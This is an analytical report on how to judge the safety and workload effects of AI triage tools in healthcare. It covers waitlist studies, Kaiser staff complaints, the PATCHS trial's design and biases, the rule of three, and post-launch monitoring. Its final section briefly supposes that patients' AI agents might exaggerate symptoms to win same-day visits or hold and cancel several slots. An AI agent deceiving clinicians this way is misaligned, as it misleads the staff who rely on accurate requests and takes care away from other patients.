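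Easier access can also bring in requests that patients wouldn't otherwise have made. Suppose a call centre handles 1,000 booking calls at 6 minutes each, or 100 hours. After an online tool opens, 1,200 patients ask for care. Half book online, a quarter phone after failing to book online, and the rest give up. The phone calls take 8 minutes each, so the call centre now needs only 40 hours. But if easier access leads to 100 more appointments of 20 minutes, clinicians have about 33 more hours of work. A report covering only the call centre would show a 60% saving and miss this extra work.

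This extra demand may be worth meeting. Some of those 100 patients may have a problem that is easier to treat now than in six months, and others may have had trouble getting through by phone. Evaluators should therefore report the additional appointments separately from the time per request, and have clinicians judge a sample of those appointments.

Counts of answered messages can also miss work, because one reply may involve two people. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Provider-to-Patient Secure Messages* (2020), 24% of nurses' replies in primary care and 43% of those in a specialty practice showed that another clinician had been involved, compared with 2% or less of physicians' replies. If a tool sends more messages to nurses, they may therefore ask physicians about some of them in person, and inbox reports will not record that work.

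When a tool produces text, the time spent correcting it is easy to overlook. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care portal conversations found that AI-drafted replies may not consistently reduce clinicians' burden and can add editing work, according to Patient Care Online (2026). Drafting replies is a different task from triage, but in both, the time spent reading and correcting the tool's output must be subtracted from the time it saves. A clinician who deletes a draft and starts again loses the time spent reading it.

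Published accounts of these message studies don't mention any measure of after-hours work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that primary care physicians and nurse practitioners handle most messages during standard hours, which is somewhat reassuring. A tool that flags messages as urgent could change that pattern if physicians begin checking for flags in the evening. The record system already stores the time of every reply, so counting after-hours replies before and after the tool is introduced would take almost no effort.

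### Patients who accept an earlier appointment

When a patient cancels, automated waitlist software offers the slot by text, email or portal message to a batch of patients with later appointments, and the first to accept gets it. Schedulers used to fill these slots by phone. *Automated Waitlists for Ambulatory Appointment Scheduling* (Woodcock, Profeta and Siegel, 2026) surveyed 127 American health systems, 90 of which reported data on these waitlists. At the median, patients filled 25% of the slots offered.

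In a closer analysis of ten systems, the median was 38.8%. Patients at these ten missed 3.1% of the appointments they got through the waitlist, compared with 6.6% of all appointments. Fewer missed appointments mean less rebooking and fewer idle clinicians, but this comparison does not by itself show that the waitlist halves missed appointments.

The comparison can't show that waitlist offers make patients less likely to miss appointments, because patients choose whether to accept them. Someone who takes a slot at short notice has read the message, can get away from work and probably wants to be seen soon. That patient was also less likely to miss the original appointment. Suppose half of all patients miss 3% of their appointments and the other half miss 10%, for an average of 6.5%. If 95% of those who accept waitlist offers come from the more reliable half, waitlist patients will miss 3.35%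 of their appointments. This nearly reproduces the published gap, even though the waitlist changed nobody's behaviour in this example.

The waitlist may still reduce missed appointments somewhat. An appointment tomorrow is harder to forget than one in three months, and a patient who has just accepted an appointment has in effect confirmed it. To measure this effect, a health system could randomly choose which eligible patients receive offers, then compare how often the two groups miss appointments, keeping patients who ignored an offer in the group that received one.

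The health systems were selected as well as the patients. Woodcock and colleagues invited the ten with the highest fill rates, then replaced two that declined and one that had submitted wrong data with the next three on the list. This sample is useful for learning what successful users do, but a poor basis for predicting a typical clinic's results. The researchers work for the Patient Access Collaborative, whose members include the surveyed systems.

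The rules at these ten systems also keep some appointments that take more work to arrange out of the waitlist. Eight of the ten exclude patients with linked appointments, such as a scan followed by a visit, and five exclude visits that need an insurer's approval in advance. Staff still have to arrange those by hand. Comparing staff time per waitlist booking with staff time per ordinary booking would therefore make the waitlist look more efficient even if the software saved no staff time.

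Staff may still have work to do after an offer goes out. A typical batch goes to ten patients, and only one can have the slot. Some of the others will open the message, find the appointment gone and perhaps phone to ask for another. A patient whose appointment moves up by a month may need records from another hospital within days, and someone has to request them. The researchers found that insurance and records requirements, and unequal access to technology, limited who could benefit. Patients who don't read texts keep their later appointments, and they may be the ones who most need a call from a scheduler.

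### What Kaiser's nurses and therapists say

Staff sometimes notice work that an evaluation leaves out, and Kaiser staff have made AI a central issue in contract negotiations. In March 2026, about 2,400 mental health professionals in Northern California held a one-day strike, and more than 23,000 nurses joined them (Associated Press, *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns*, 2026). Nurses planned further pickets across California on 1 September over short staffing and AI protections (Vinasco, *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*, 2026).

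The most specific complaint about triage concerns Kaiser's e-visit tool, an online questionnaire for patients who think they may have anxiety or depression. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) told state regulators that no licensed clinician reviews the tool's recommendations, which may be therapy, a class or a self-care app. CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) reports that therapists told a San Francisco hearing in July that, before 2023, licensed triage teams took brief histories by phone and screened for self-harm. The union says clerical staff or the tool now does most of this work.

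Therapists argue that the triage work comes back later and in a worse form. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a therapist on the union's bargaining committee, said she sees patients about two weeks after the new system has triaged them, and that their symptoms are much more severe than they used to be. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) reports that Harimandir Khalsa's psychiatric triage team at Kaiser's Walnut Creek centre has shrunk from nine people to three in just over three years. On a typical day Khalsa takes almost two dozen triage calls, up to a third of them from patients who have struggled to get appropriate care. Some tell her they have been "sent all over the place".

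If Khalsa's account is typical, up to eight of her daily calls result partly from earlier failures elsewhere in the system. An evaluation of the e-visit tool that counted only completed questionnaires would record those failures as successes. But it is unclear from her account how many of the callers used the tool, and losing six colleagues could produce the same frustration without any software.

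Kaiser rejects the union's description, saying that the e-visit tool doesn't use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or determine medical necessity, and that licensed professionals still make the clinical decisions. It also says that therapists and NUHW representatives helped develop the tool, and that every screen shows a phone number for reaching a person, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*. The company reports average waits of six days for non-urgent mental health appointments and says patients get urgent ones within 48 hours. These response times address a complaint about delays but don't show how much work each therapist has.

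Marcucci-Morris told the hearing that a recommendation appears in less than two seconds, according to CBS News' *Kaiser mental health workers bring contract fight over AI*. An earlier Kaiser blog post, quoted by CalMatters, said that a health care professional reviews patients' answers and that members receive a reply within four hours. The two sides may partly be describing different moments, if the software makes a recommendation first and a clinician reads the answers later. Time-stamped records would show whether this happens for patients with anxiety or depression, and how many minutes the clinician spends. California's Department of Managed Health Care is investigating the complaint.

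The advice nurses' objections are mostly about pace. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup that they routinely face criticism or evaluation meetings if calls last longer than 15 minutes, although calls through an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more. Kaiser says it doesn't use average call time to assess performance. One nurse, Pa Vue, has seen colleagues receive lower scores for overriding the software's recommendations, which would make a low override rate at the call centre even harder to interpret.

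Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and seven nurses are too few to represent the roughly 1,000 in Kaiser's call centres. The nurses also acknowledge that they rarely learn what happens to a patient after a call. A public records request in 2024 found no patient complaints to the state regulator about Kaiser's call times. This is weak evidence either way, because patients may not know that their call ended too soon. The nurses are much better placed to report their own strain than patient outcomes, and call and message logs are no substitute for asking them about that strain.

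Some of the fear is about the future. The therapists' union, NUHW, doesn't claim that Kaiser uses AI to provide therapy now, but it expects the technology to become good enough to tempt the company to do so. Kaiser denies that it is replacing therapists with AI and says it has hired more mental health workers. It has also offered NUHW a joint committee on AI, modelled on an agreement with another group of unions. Such a committee could ask how many licensed triage staff Kaiser has employed since before 2023, how many calls and messages each one has handled, and how many hours they have worked after their shifts. Kaiser should already have most of these figures.

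## Judging what a report shows about safety

A tool could shorten queues, speed up replies and satisfy patients while a few patients with serious problems waited too long. Health systems and suppliers often present those three results as signs that a tool is safe, but readers could not detect such delays from most published reports.

### Five questions to ask

A reader can learn most of what a report shows about safety by asking five questions:

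1. What exactly is the claim? "Safe" might mean that the tool agreed with nurses, that nobody complained, or that no more patients died than before.
2. What is the denominator? A percentage might describe all requests, only the flagged ones, or a few dozen test cases.
3. Whom did the researchers follow up, and for how long? Patients whom nobody traced provide no evidence about harm.
4. What is the comparator? The best one is a similar group of patients who used the old system at the same time.
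5. Who built the tool, who paid for the study, and who judged the results?

NHS England, for example, announced a 29% fall in phone queues for its NHS App triage tool. The figure comes from one practice in Sussex and is about people waiting on the phone, so it doesn't directly measure safety. Phone data also can't show what happened to patients who used the tool instead of ringing.

It took some effort to find out what the figure was compared with. *The Miracle Statistic Revisited* (2026), from Trust the Evidence, a newsletter critical of the announcement, reports that NHS England's press office eventually said the figure came from an unpublished internal evaluation. A preprint about the same pilot compared the software's decisions with those of GPs but did not analyse phone queues. The internal evaluation compared monthly averages for December 2024 to April 2025 with those for the same months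 a year later, according to Trust the Evidence's *Statistics, claims and AI* (2026). Using the same months was sensible because it allows for seasonal differences, but this evaluation, like the one at the Groves, had no other practice for comparison.

NHS England assessed a tool that it was already planning to offer to every app user. The newsletter asked for the protocol and the definition of "queuing", and complained to the statistics regulator. The newsletter says the regulator upheld the complaint. The 29% figure is weak evidence about phone queues and provides none about missed emergencies.

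Different kinds of result answer different questions:

| Result | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the tool agreed with the reference standard on the cases tested | Whether patients got the right care, or came to harm |
| Response time | How soon staff opened or answered requests | Whether the answer was right, or whether urgent requests rated as routine waited longer |
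| Satisfaction | How patients who replied felt about the service | Whether a patient who was pleased with an appointment needed an ambulance |
| No reported incidents | That nobody filed a report through the channels checked | That no harm occurred |
| Patient outcomes | Whether patients did better or worse, given a fair comparison and enough patients | Harms too rare for the study's size, or too slow for its follow-up |

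### Missed patients who stay uncounted

The most serious gap in safety reports is that they omit most of the cases the tool misses, because staff seldom check the patients it doesn't flag.

PATCHS is an online form that patients use to contact their GP practice. Its optional AI Triage add-on rates each request as emergency, urgent or routine, and staff can change the rating. In their trial plan, *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations*, Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis (2024) count a "routine" rating as correct if staff leave it unchanged, because there is no gold standard for judging requests in patients' own words. If staff overlook a wrong "routine" rating, it is therefore counted as correct.

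If a report counts only the errors that staff notice, less careful checking makes the tool look more accurate. Suppose 100 urgent requests arrive and the tool flags 80 of them, so its actual sensitivity is 80%. If staff notice 10 of the 20 it missed, the other 10 count as correct "routine" ratings, and the measured sensitivity is 80 out of 90, or 89%. If staff notice none, the measured sensitivity is 100%.

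The remedy is for clinicians to read a random sample of unflagged requests, as described earlier for silent running, and for the health system to link all unflagged requests to later emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths. Linking records costs little per patient, so it can cover far more people than clinicians could phone. It can also reveal emergencies that weren't obvious from the request.

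Counting emergency visits isn't enough to show whether a tool missed emergencies. Suppose 1% of patients would visit an emergency department within two weeks for reasons unrelated to their request. Among 100,000 unflagged requests, that is 1,000 visits, and chance could move the total by about 60 in either direction. If the tool missed 50 emergencies, the extra visits would be hard to distinguish from this variation. Clinicians would have to compare the hospital records with the original requests, which would take one reviewer 175 hours for 1,050 records at ten minutes each. They would find the worst cases sooner if they started with deaths and admissions for conditions such as heart attack, stroke and sepsis.

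Linkage to hospital records misses patients treated at hospitals outside the data set and those who suffer a week of avoidable pain without going to hospital. A delayed cancer diagnosis might not appear for months. Some requests give no hint of the emergency, so a follow-up study should report both how many patients came to harm and how many of those had described a warning sign.

Patients who need more care after triage weren't necessarily triaged wrongly. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative* describes a project in which 101 patients waiting for a psychiatric evaluation used an AI-assisted triage program. Of those it assigned to less intensive treatment, 63.29% did not need a psychiatric consultation later. That percentage matches 50 of 79 patients, which would mean that 29 did need one. For some of the 29, it may have been sensible to start with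 the least intensive treatment and add more later. The project did follow up the patients assigned to less intensive treatment, which many larger studies don't do.

### What "no harm" can rule out

Suppose researchers follow 3,000 patients and find that the tool harmed none of them. The true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If each patient has a probability p of being harmed, the chance of seeing no harm among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

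(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a study finds no harm among its patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 patients, the limit is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 3,000 patients would be harmed over 3 million requests, about as many encounters as the Intelligent Navigator study covered.

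| Patients followed, none harmed | Highest rate still plausible | Harms at that rate in 3 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 30 |

To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, researchers must follow about 30,000 patients if they find no harm, or about 47,000 if they find a single case. If their follow-up detects only half of all harms, they need about 60,000 even when they find none. A smaller study can't exclude that rate, but this doesn't mean that the tool probably harms that many people.

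Even low rates of harm matter because patients submit so many requests. *AI Triage in Primary Care* reports that patients in England submitted about 2.7 million online consultations in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. At the October 2025 volume, a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would affect about 830 patients a month.

The approximation is too crude for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) tested two general-purpose chatbots and the NHS 111 online symptom checker on ten simulated cases. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while NHS 111 rated one as less urgent than it was. A chatbot that missed 45% of such emergencies would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right, so the test is far too small to show that either chatbot is safer than NHS 111.

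### How PATCHS handles urgent requests

The PATCHS trial has a stronger design than most studies of these tools because it compares practices that have AI Triage with similar practices that don't. Spectra Analytics launched PATCHS in 2020. By the time of the trial plan, about 1,000 English practices used it, and about 200 of them had switched on the AI add-on.

Without the add-on, requests arrive in the practice's inbox with the oldest at the top, and receptionists are usually the first to read them. With the add-on, the software combines the patient's text with their age, sex and type of request. It flags emergencies in red and urgent requests in orange, moves both to the top, and fills in the urgency rating for staff to accept or change.

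The add-on also advises patients directly. If it detects an emergency, it immediately tells the patient to contact emergency services. Outside opening hours, it directs urgent cases to NHS 111. If it rates a request as routine, the patient may see self-help advice and can then cancel the request. Cancelled requests don't appear in the practice's main inbox, though staff can find them in a separate folder. A mistaken "routine" rating could therefore lead a patient to cancel a request before anyone reads it.

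The developers trained the first version on 43,998 requests from 52 practices, using the urgency flags that staff had applied. It found 84% of urgent and emergency requests in the original test set and 94% in a later evaluation at 14 early-adopter practices. If staff in the later evaluation could see the software's rating before choosing their own, some of that improvement may have come from staff agreeing with the software.

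### The trial's design

Brown and colleagues planned to recruit at least 40 practices that had used PATCHS for a year without the AI Triage add-on. Half would receive the add-on for 12 months while the rest continued without it. The University of Manchester would randomise practices in blocks and try to match the groups on characteristics such as size, deprivation and previous delays.

Spectra would contact only the practices chosen to receive the tool. In earlier trials, the researchers had found that practices became disappointed and lost interest when they knew they were in the control group, which could distort the comparison. Control practices could still ask for AI Triage at any time, because Spectra already offered it to all customers.

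The primary outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that staff complete late. An emergency request counts as late after 24 hours and an urgent one after 48. In an earlier analysis of 122,504 requests, 6.5% were urgent or emergency, and about a quarter of those were late. Patients and clinicians advising the researchers thought a fall from 25% to 20% would be worthwhile. Lateness is a better outcome than accuracy because it matters to patients, but it doesn't measure whether staff made the right decision about each request.

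A simple calculation suggested that 2,928 urgent requests would be enough to detect that fall, but it did not account for differences between practices. Brown and colleagues therefore simulated the trial with 40 practices. The chance of detecting the fall was 100% if practices didn't differ, 72% or 53% with modest differences, and 21% with large ones, so the tool may work even if the trial finds no significant effect.

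### How the PATCHS result could mislead

The trial defines "urgent" differently in the two groups. At control practices, only requests that staff mark as urgent or emergency count. At practices with AI Triage, requests that the software flags also count unless staff change the rating.

Suppose a control practice has 100 urgent requests and completes 25 of them late, a delay rate of 25%. A practice with the tool might have the same 100 requests and 25 delays, plus 25 routine requests that the software wrongly flagged as urgent and staff completed on time. Its delay rate would be 25 out of 125, or 20%. That drop is exactly the trial's target, even though no urgent patient got help sooner.

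To check for this, the researchers plan to run the software silently on the control practices' requests and repeat the analysis using its ratings to define urgency in both groups. That result will be worth reading alongside the main one. The main analysis also assumes that patients who cancel after seeing the software's advice found care elsewhere without delay, and another analysis will exclude these patients.

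Practices that decline AI Triage or don't reply will count as controls in the main analysis, which weakens the benefit of random allocation. If the practices that decline are mostly short-staffed and slow, moving them into the control group will make the tool look better. The researchers will also analyse these practices in the group they were randomly assigned to, and that comparison deserves more weight if many decline.

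### Late registration and the supplier's role

Researchers register trials in advance so that they can't change the outcome unnoticed after seeing the data. Brown and colleagues promised to register theirs in advance, but ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), the trial's public registry record, marks the registration as retrospective. The team submitted it on 21 May 2024, about three weeks after recruitment began, and completed it on 23 October after consulting the trial's public contributors about the editor's questions.

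The delay departs from good practice but probably doesn't seriously threaten the result. The protocol is dated 1 March 2024, and the university wasn't due to receive the main outcome data until the 12-month period had ended. But the registry didn't post the protocol until November 2024, so outsiders have to trust the earlier date.

The supplier's involvement matters more. The trial's chief investigator, Benjamin Brown, is Spectra's part-time chief medical officer and owns shares in the company. THIS Institute's *Using AI to help prioritise urgent GP care requests* also lists a co-investigator from Patchs Health. Spectra supplies the data, recruits the practices and investigates safety incidents.

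The researchers declared Brown's interests and included several safeguards. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) pays for the trial, an independent committee oversees it, and only the university team analyses the data. The team promised to publish its analysis code and any negative findings. Spectra holds the list of which practices have the tool and withholds it from the analysts until the analysis is final. This blinding may be hard to maintain, because the outcome is defined differently in each group and only one group's patients see the software's messages.

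Before the trial had reported, the Health Research Authority's *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage*, a summary of a related study by the same team, stated that the tool "has been shown to reduce delays" at a small number of practices. But the trial protocol describes the effect of AI triage on delays as not yet studied. Until the team publishes the evidence behind the earlier claim, the protocol's description is safer to rely on.

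The trial was due to finish on 30 April 2026. ISRCTN lists no results, and the team does not appear to have published any by November 2026. A gap of several months is normal for a trial of this size.

### Why the trial can't measure rare harm

The trial will count emergency visits and admissions, but it can't connect them to individual requests. Spectra removes patients' identities and deletes the key before sharing the data, so the researchers can link hospital records only to a whole practice. If a practice's patients make 4,000 emergency visits a year, ten extra visits from emergencies the tool missed would add only 0.25% to the total.

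A change in emergency visits would also be hard to interpret. Visits might rise because a tool correctly sent more patients with heart attacks to hospital, or because it sent patients there unnecessarily. The researchers do not plan to evaluate patients' health outcomes, partly because the requests cover so many different problems.

The trial may also be too small to detect an increase in harm. Its sample-size calculation assumes that each practice receives 50 urgent or emergency requests a month. At that rate, 20 practices with the tool would receive 12,000 in a year, out of about 185,000 requests of all kinds. Researchers would need about 235,000 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in harm from 1 to 2 per 10,000 requests. They would need even more in this trial, because patients at the same practice tend to have similar experiences.

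A follow-on project is expected to include 226,821 patients at PATCHS practices, according to Veeva's *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care*. It aims to develop better AI models and check whether they are fair to different groups, but it isn't randomised. Its size will help researchers study rare harm only if they find out what happened to the patients the software rated as routine.

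### The Oxford and RAND evaluation

A separate evaluation covers AI triage across the NHS instead of one product. The University of Oxford and RAND Europe, a research organisation, are carrying it out through a joint centre that the NIHR funds, according to RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*. It is due to end in January 2027. Shaw and colleagues set out six questions:

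1. What counts as AI-enabled triage, and why is interest in it growing?
2. Which products and suppliers exist now, and how is the market likely to change?
3. How do NHS services use these tools, how well do they work, and what affects the results?
4. What would good AI triage look like to patients, staff, suppliers and policymakers?
5. How can the NHS add AI triage to the NHS App while managing risks to safety and fairness?
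6. What evidence should services use to decide whether to adopt, continue or stop using a tool?

The researchers will review existing studies, interview patients and staff, observe practice staff at work, and hold workshops. These methods are well suited to finding problems that a trial might miss, such as a form that times out before a patient with poor eyesight can finish it, but they can't establish how often a tool misses an emergency.

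The sixth question could have the most practical value. Shaw and colleagues plan to produce a monitoring framework that local services can use, including to decide whether to discontinue a tool. They expect to finish well before the NHS App tool's planned full rollout in April 2028, so the government could make further expansion depend on the recommended checks, if ministers are willing to delay it.

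### Monitoring after launch

Even a good trial measures a tool only as it was at the time. Patients' problems and wording change, a practice may start using the form for a new group of patients, and suppliers update their models. The resulting loss of accuracy is called drift. Tracking the number of alerts per 1,000 requests is an easy way to spot drift early, but that number can stay constant while the tool flags the wrong patients, so clinicians also need to keep auditing unflagged requests.

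Developers trained PATCHS on urgency ratings chosen by staff, but at practices with the AI Triage add-on, the software fills in that rating first. If developers retrain it on ratings that staff accepted without much thought, the new version will learn the old one's mistakes. Ratings from practices without the add-on, or from clinicians who can't see the software's answer, would be safer training data.

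The health system should test every update on a fixed set of its own cases before patients use it, and record which version handled each request. Without that record, if the supplier updates the software after a missed emergency, investigators might not know which version was involved. Shaw and colleagues note that some American rules let suppliers make planned changes within agreed limits without full reapproval. UK health services don't currently use medical AI that keeps learning on its own, which makes it easier to know when the software has changed.

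Near-miss reports, in which someone catches an error before it causes harm, can reveal problems that don't appear in statistics. Staff need a quick way to report near misses, and the reports should go to the health system as well as the supplier. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it can rise when the tool gets worse or when staff become more willing to report. A service that receives none in a year should suspect that staff aren't reporting.

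Checks on separate groups of patients matter too. The PATCHS researchers will compare the software's accuracy by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and use of a language other than English. But they plan to test whether its effect on delays differs between groups only if they find an overall effect. A tool that sped up care for younger patients and slowed it for older ones might have no overall effect, so the second test would be worth doing regardless. The rule of three also applies to each group separately. If researchers follow 300 patients who write in Polish and find no harm, the rate of harm in that group could still be 1 in 100.

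A health system should decide before launch what would make it switch the tool off, because managers will be tempted to explain away bad results once a service depends on it. The limits below are examples, and each service would need its own.

| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Daily test using obvious invented emergencies | Any missed | Stop automatic handling immediately |
| Monthly audit of 2,000 unflagged requests | Six or more urgent requests missed | Have staff read every request while clinicians investigate |
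| Model update | Worse results on the fixed test cases | Keep the previous version |
| A patient suffers serious harm after a "routine" rating | One case with a clear warning sign in the request | Pause automatic handling of similar requests |

The audit limit is based on clinicians normally finding two missed requests a month. At that rate, they would find six or more by chance in about 1 month in 60. If the true rate tripled, the audit would have a 55% chance of reaching the limit in the first month and a 91% chance of reaching it within three. A larger audit would detect the change sooner.

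Someone on duty must have the authority to switch the tool off at night, without waiting for a committee or the supplier. The service also needs enough staff to handle requests without it. At a practice like the Groves, where software booked nine in ten appointments, receptionists would have to arrange most of them by hand. Staff should practise working without the tool, because they are unlikely to switch it off if they can't manage without it.

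### Requests from patients' own AI agents

Monitoring will become harder if software starts writing to health systems on patients' behalf. Bruce (2026) reported in *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* that Nabile Safdar, Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, said in November 2026 that patients' AI agents were coming and that health systems would have to block them or build their own. An agent here is a program that can carry out a task, such as finding and booking an appointment, instead of only answering questions.

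Clinics are adding agents too. Amazon announced the same month that its Connect Health product could handle incoming calls by itself, including outside office hours (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). Amazon says its customers estimate that up to 60% of patient calls are routine. Will Kimbrough, a physician who leads clinical AI at Amazon Health Services, also wants to build agents for patients that help them find their way through the health system. A patient's agent might then arrange an appointment with a clinic's agent without anyone reading or hearing the request.

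TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it* (2026) reports that some health systems already offer patients AI help with writing portal messages. This help could benefit people who find writing difficult, and a good agent might ask about breathlessness before sending a message about a tight chest. But an agent could also turn "refill, and my chest has felt tight since last night" into a polite refill request, leaving out the chest symptom. The clinic's tool would then correctly rate the message as routine, and an audit of that message would find no mistake.

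An agent may also advise a patient not to contact the clinic. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave ChatGPT Health 960 invented scenarios, and it underestimated the urgency of 48% of the emergencies, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026). It did better on textbook emergencies such as stroke. The product may have improved since, but patients who take a chatbot's advice to stay at home never submit a request, so any follow-up study of the clinic's flagged and unflagged patients will miss them.

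A ban on agents would be hard to enforce, because patients can paste an agent's text into the form themselves. It would also shut out some people who need the help. It would be more practical to ask whether software wrote the request, keep the patient's original words alongside the agent's version, and audit these requests separately. Testers could also submit the same symptoms in a patient's words and in an agent's, and check whether the assigned urgency differs.

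Agents may change the number of requests as well as the wording. An agent that contacts five clinics for the earliest appointment could hold five slots and then cancel four. An agent that learns which words lead to a same-day visit might exaggerate symptoms. Clinics can limit how many slots a patient holds, but treating every agent's message with suspicion would endanger patients who really are ill.

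The most important safeguard is making sure that emergency advice reaches a person. If the clinic's tool replies "call an ambulance now" to a program that is checking for appointments while the patient sleeps or drives, the patient may never see the reply. The clinic should require a working phone number for every request and have a nurse call the patient when a program's message triggers an alert.
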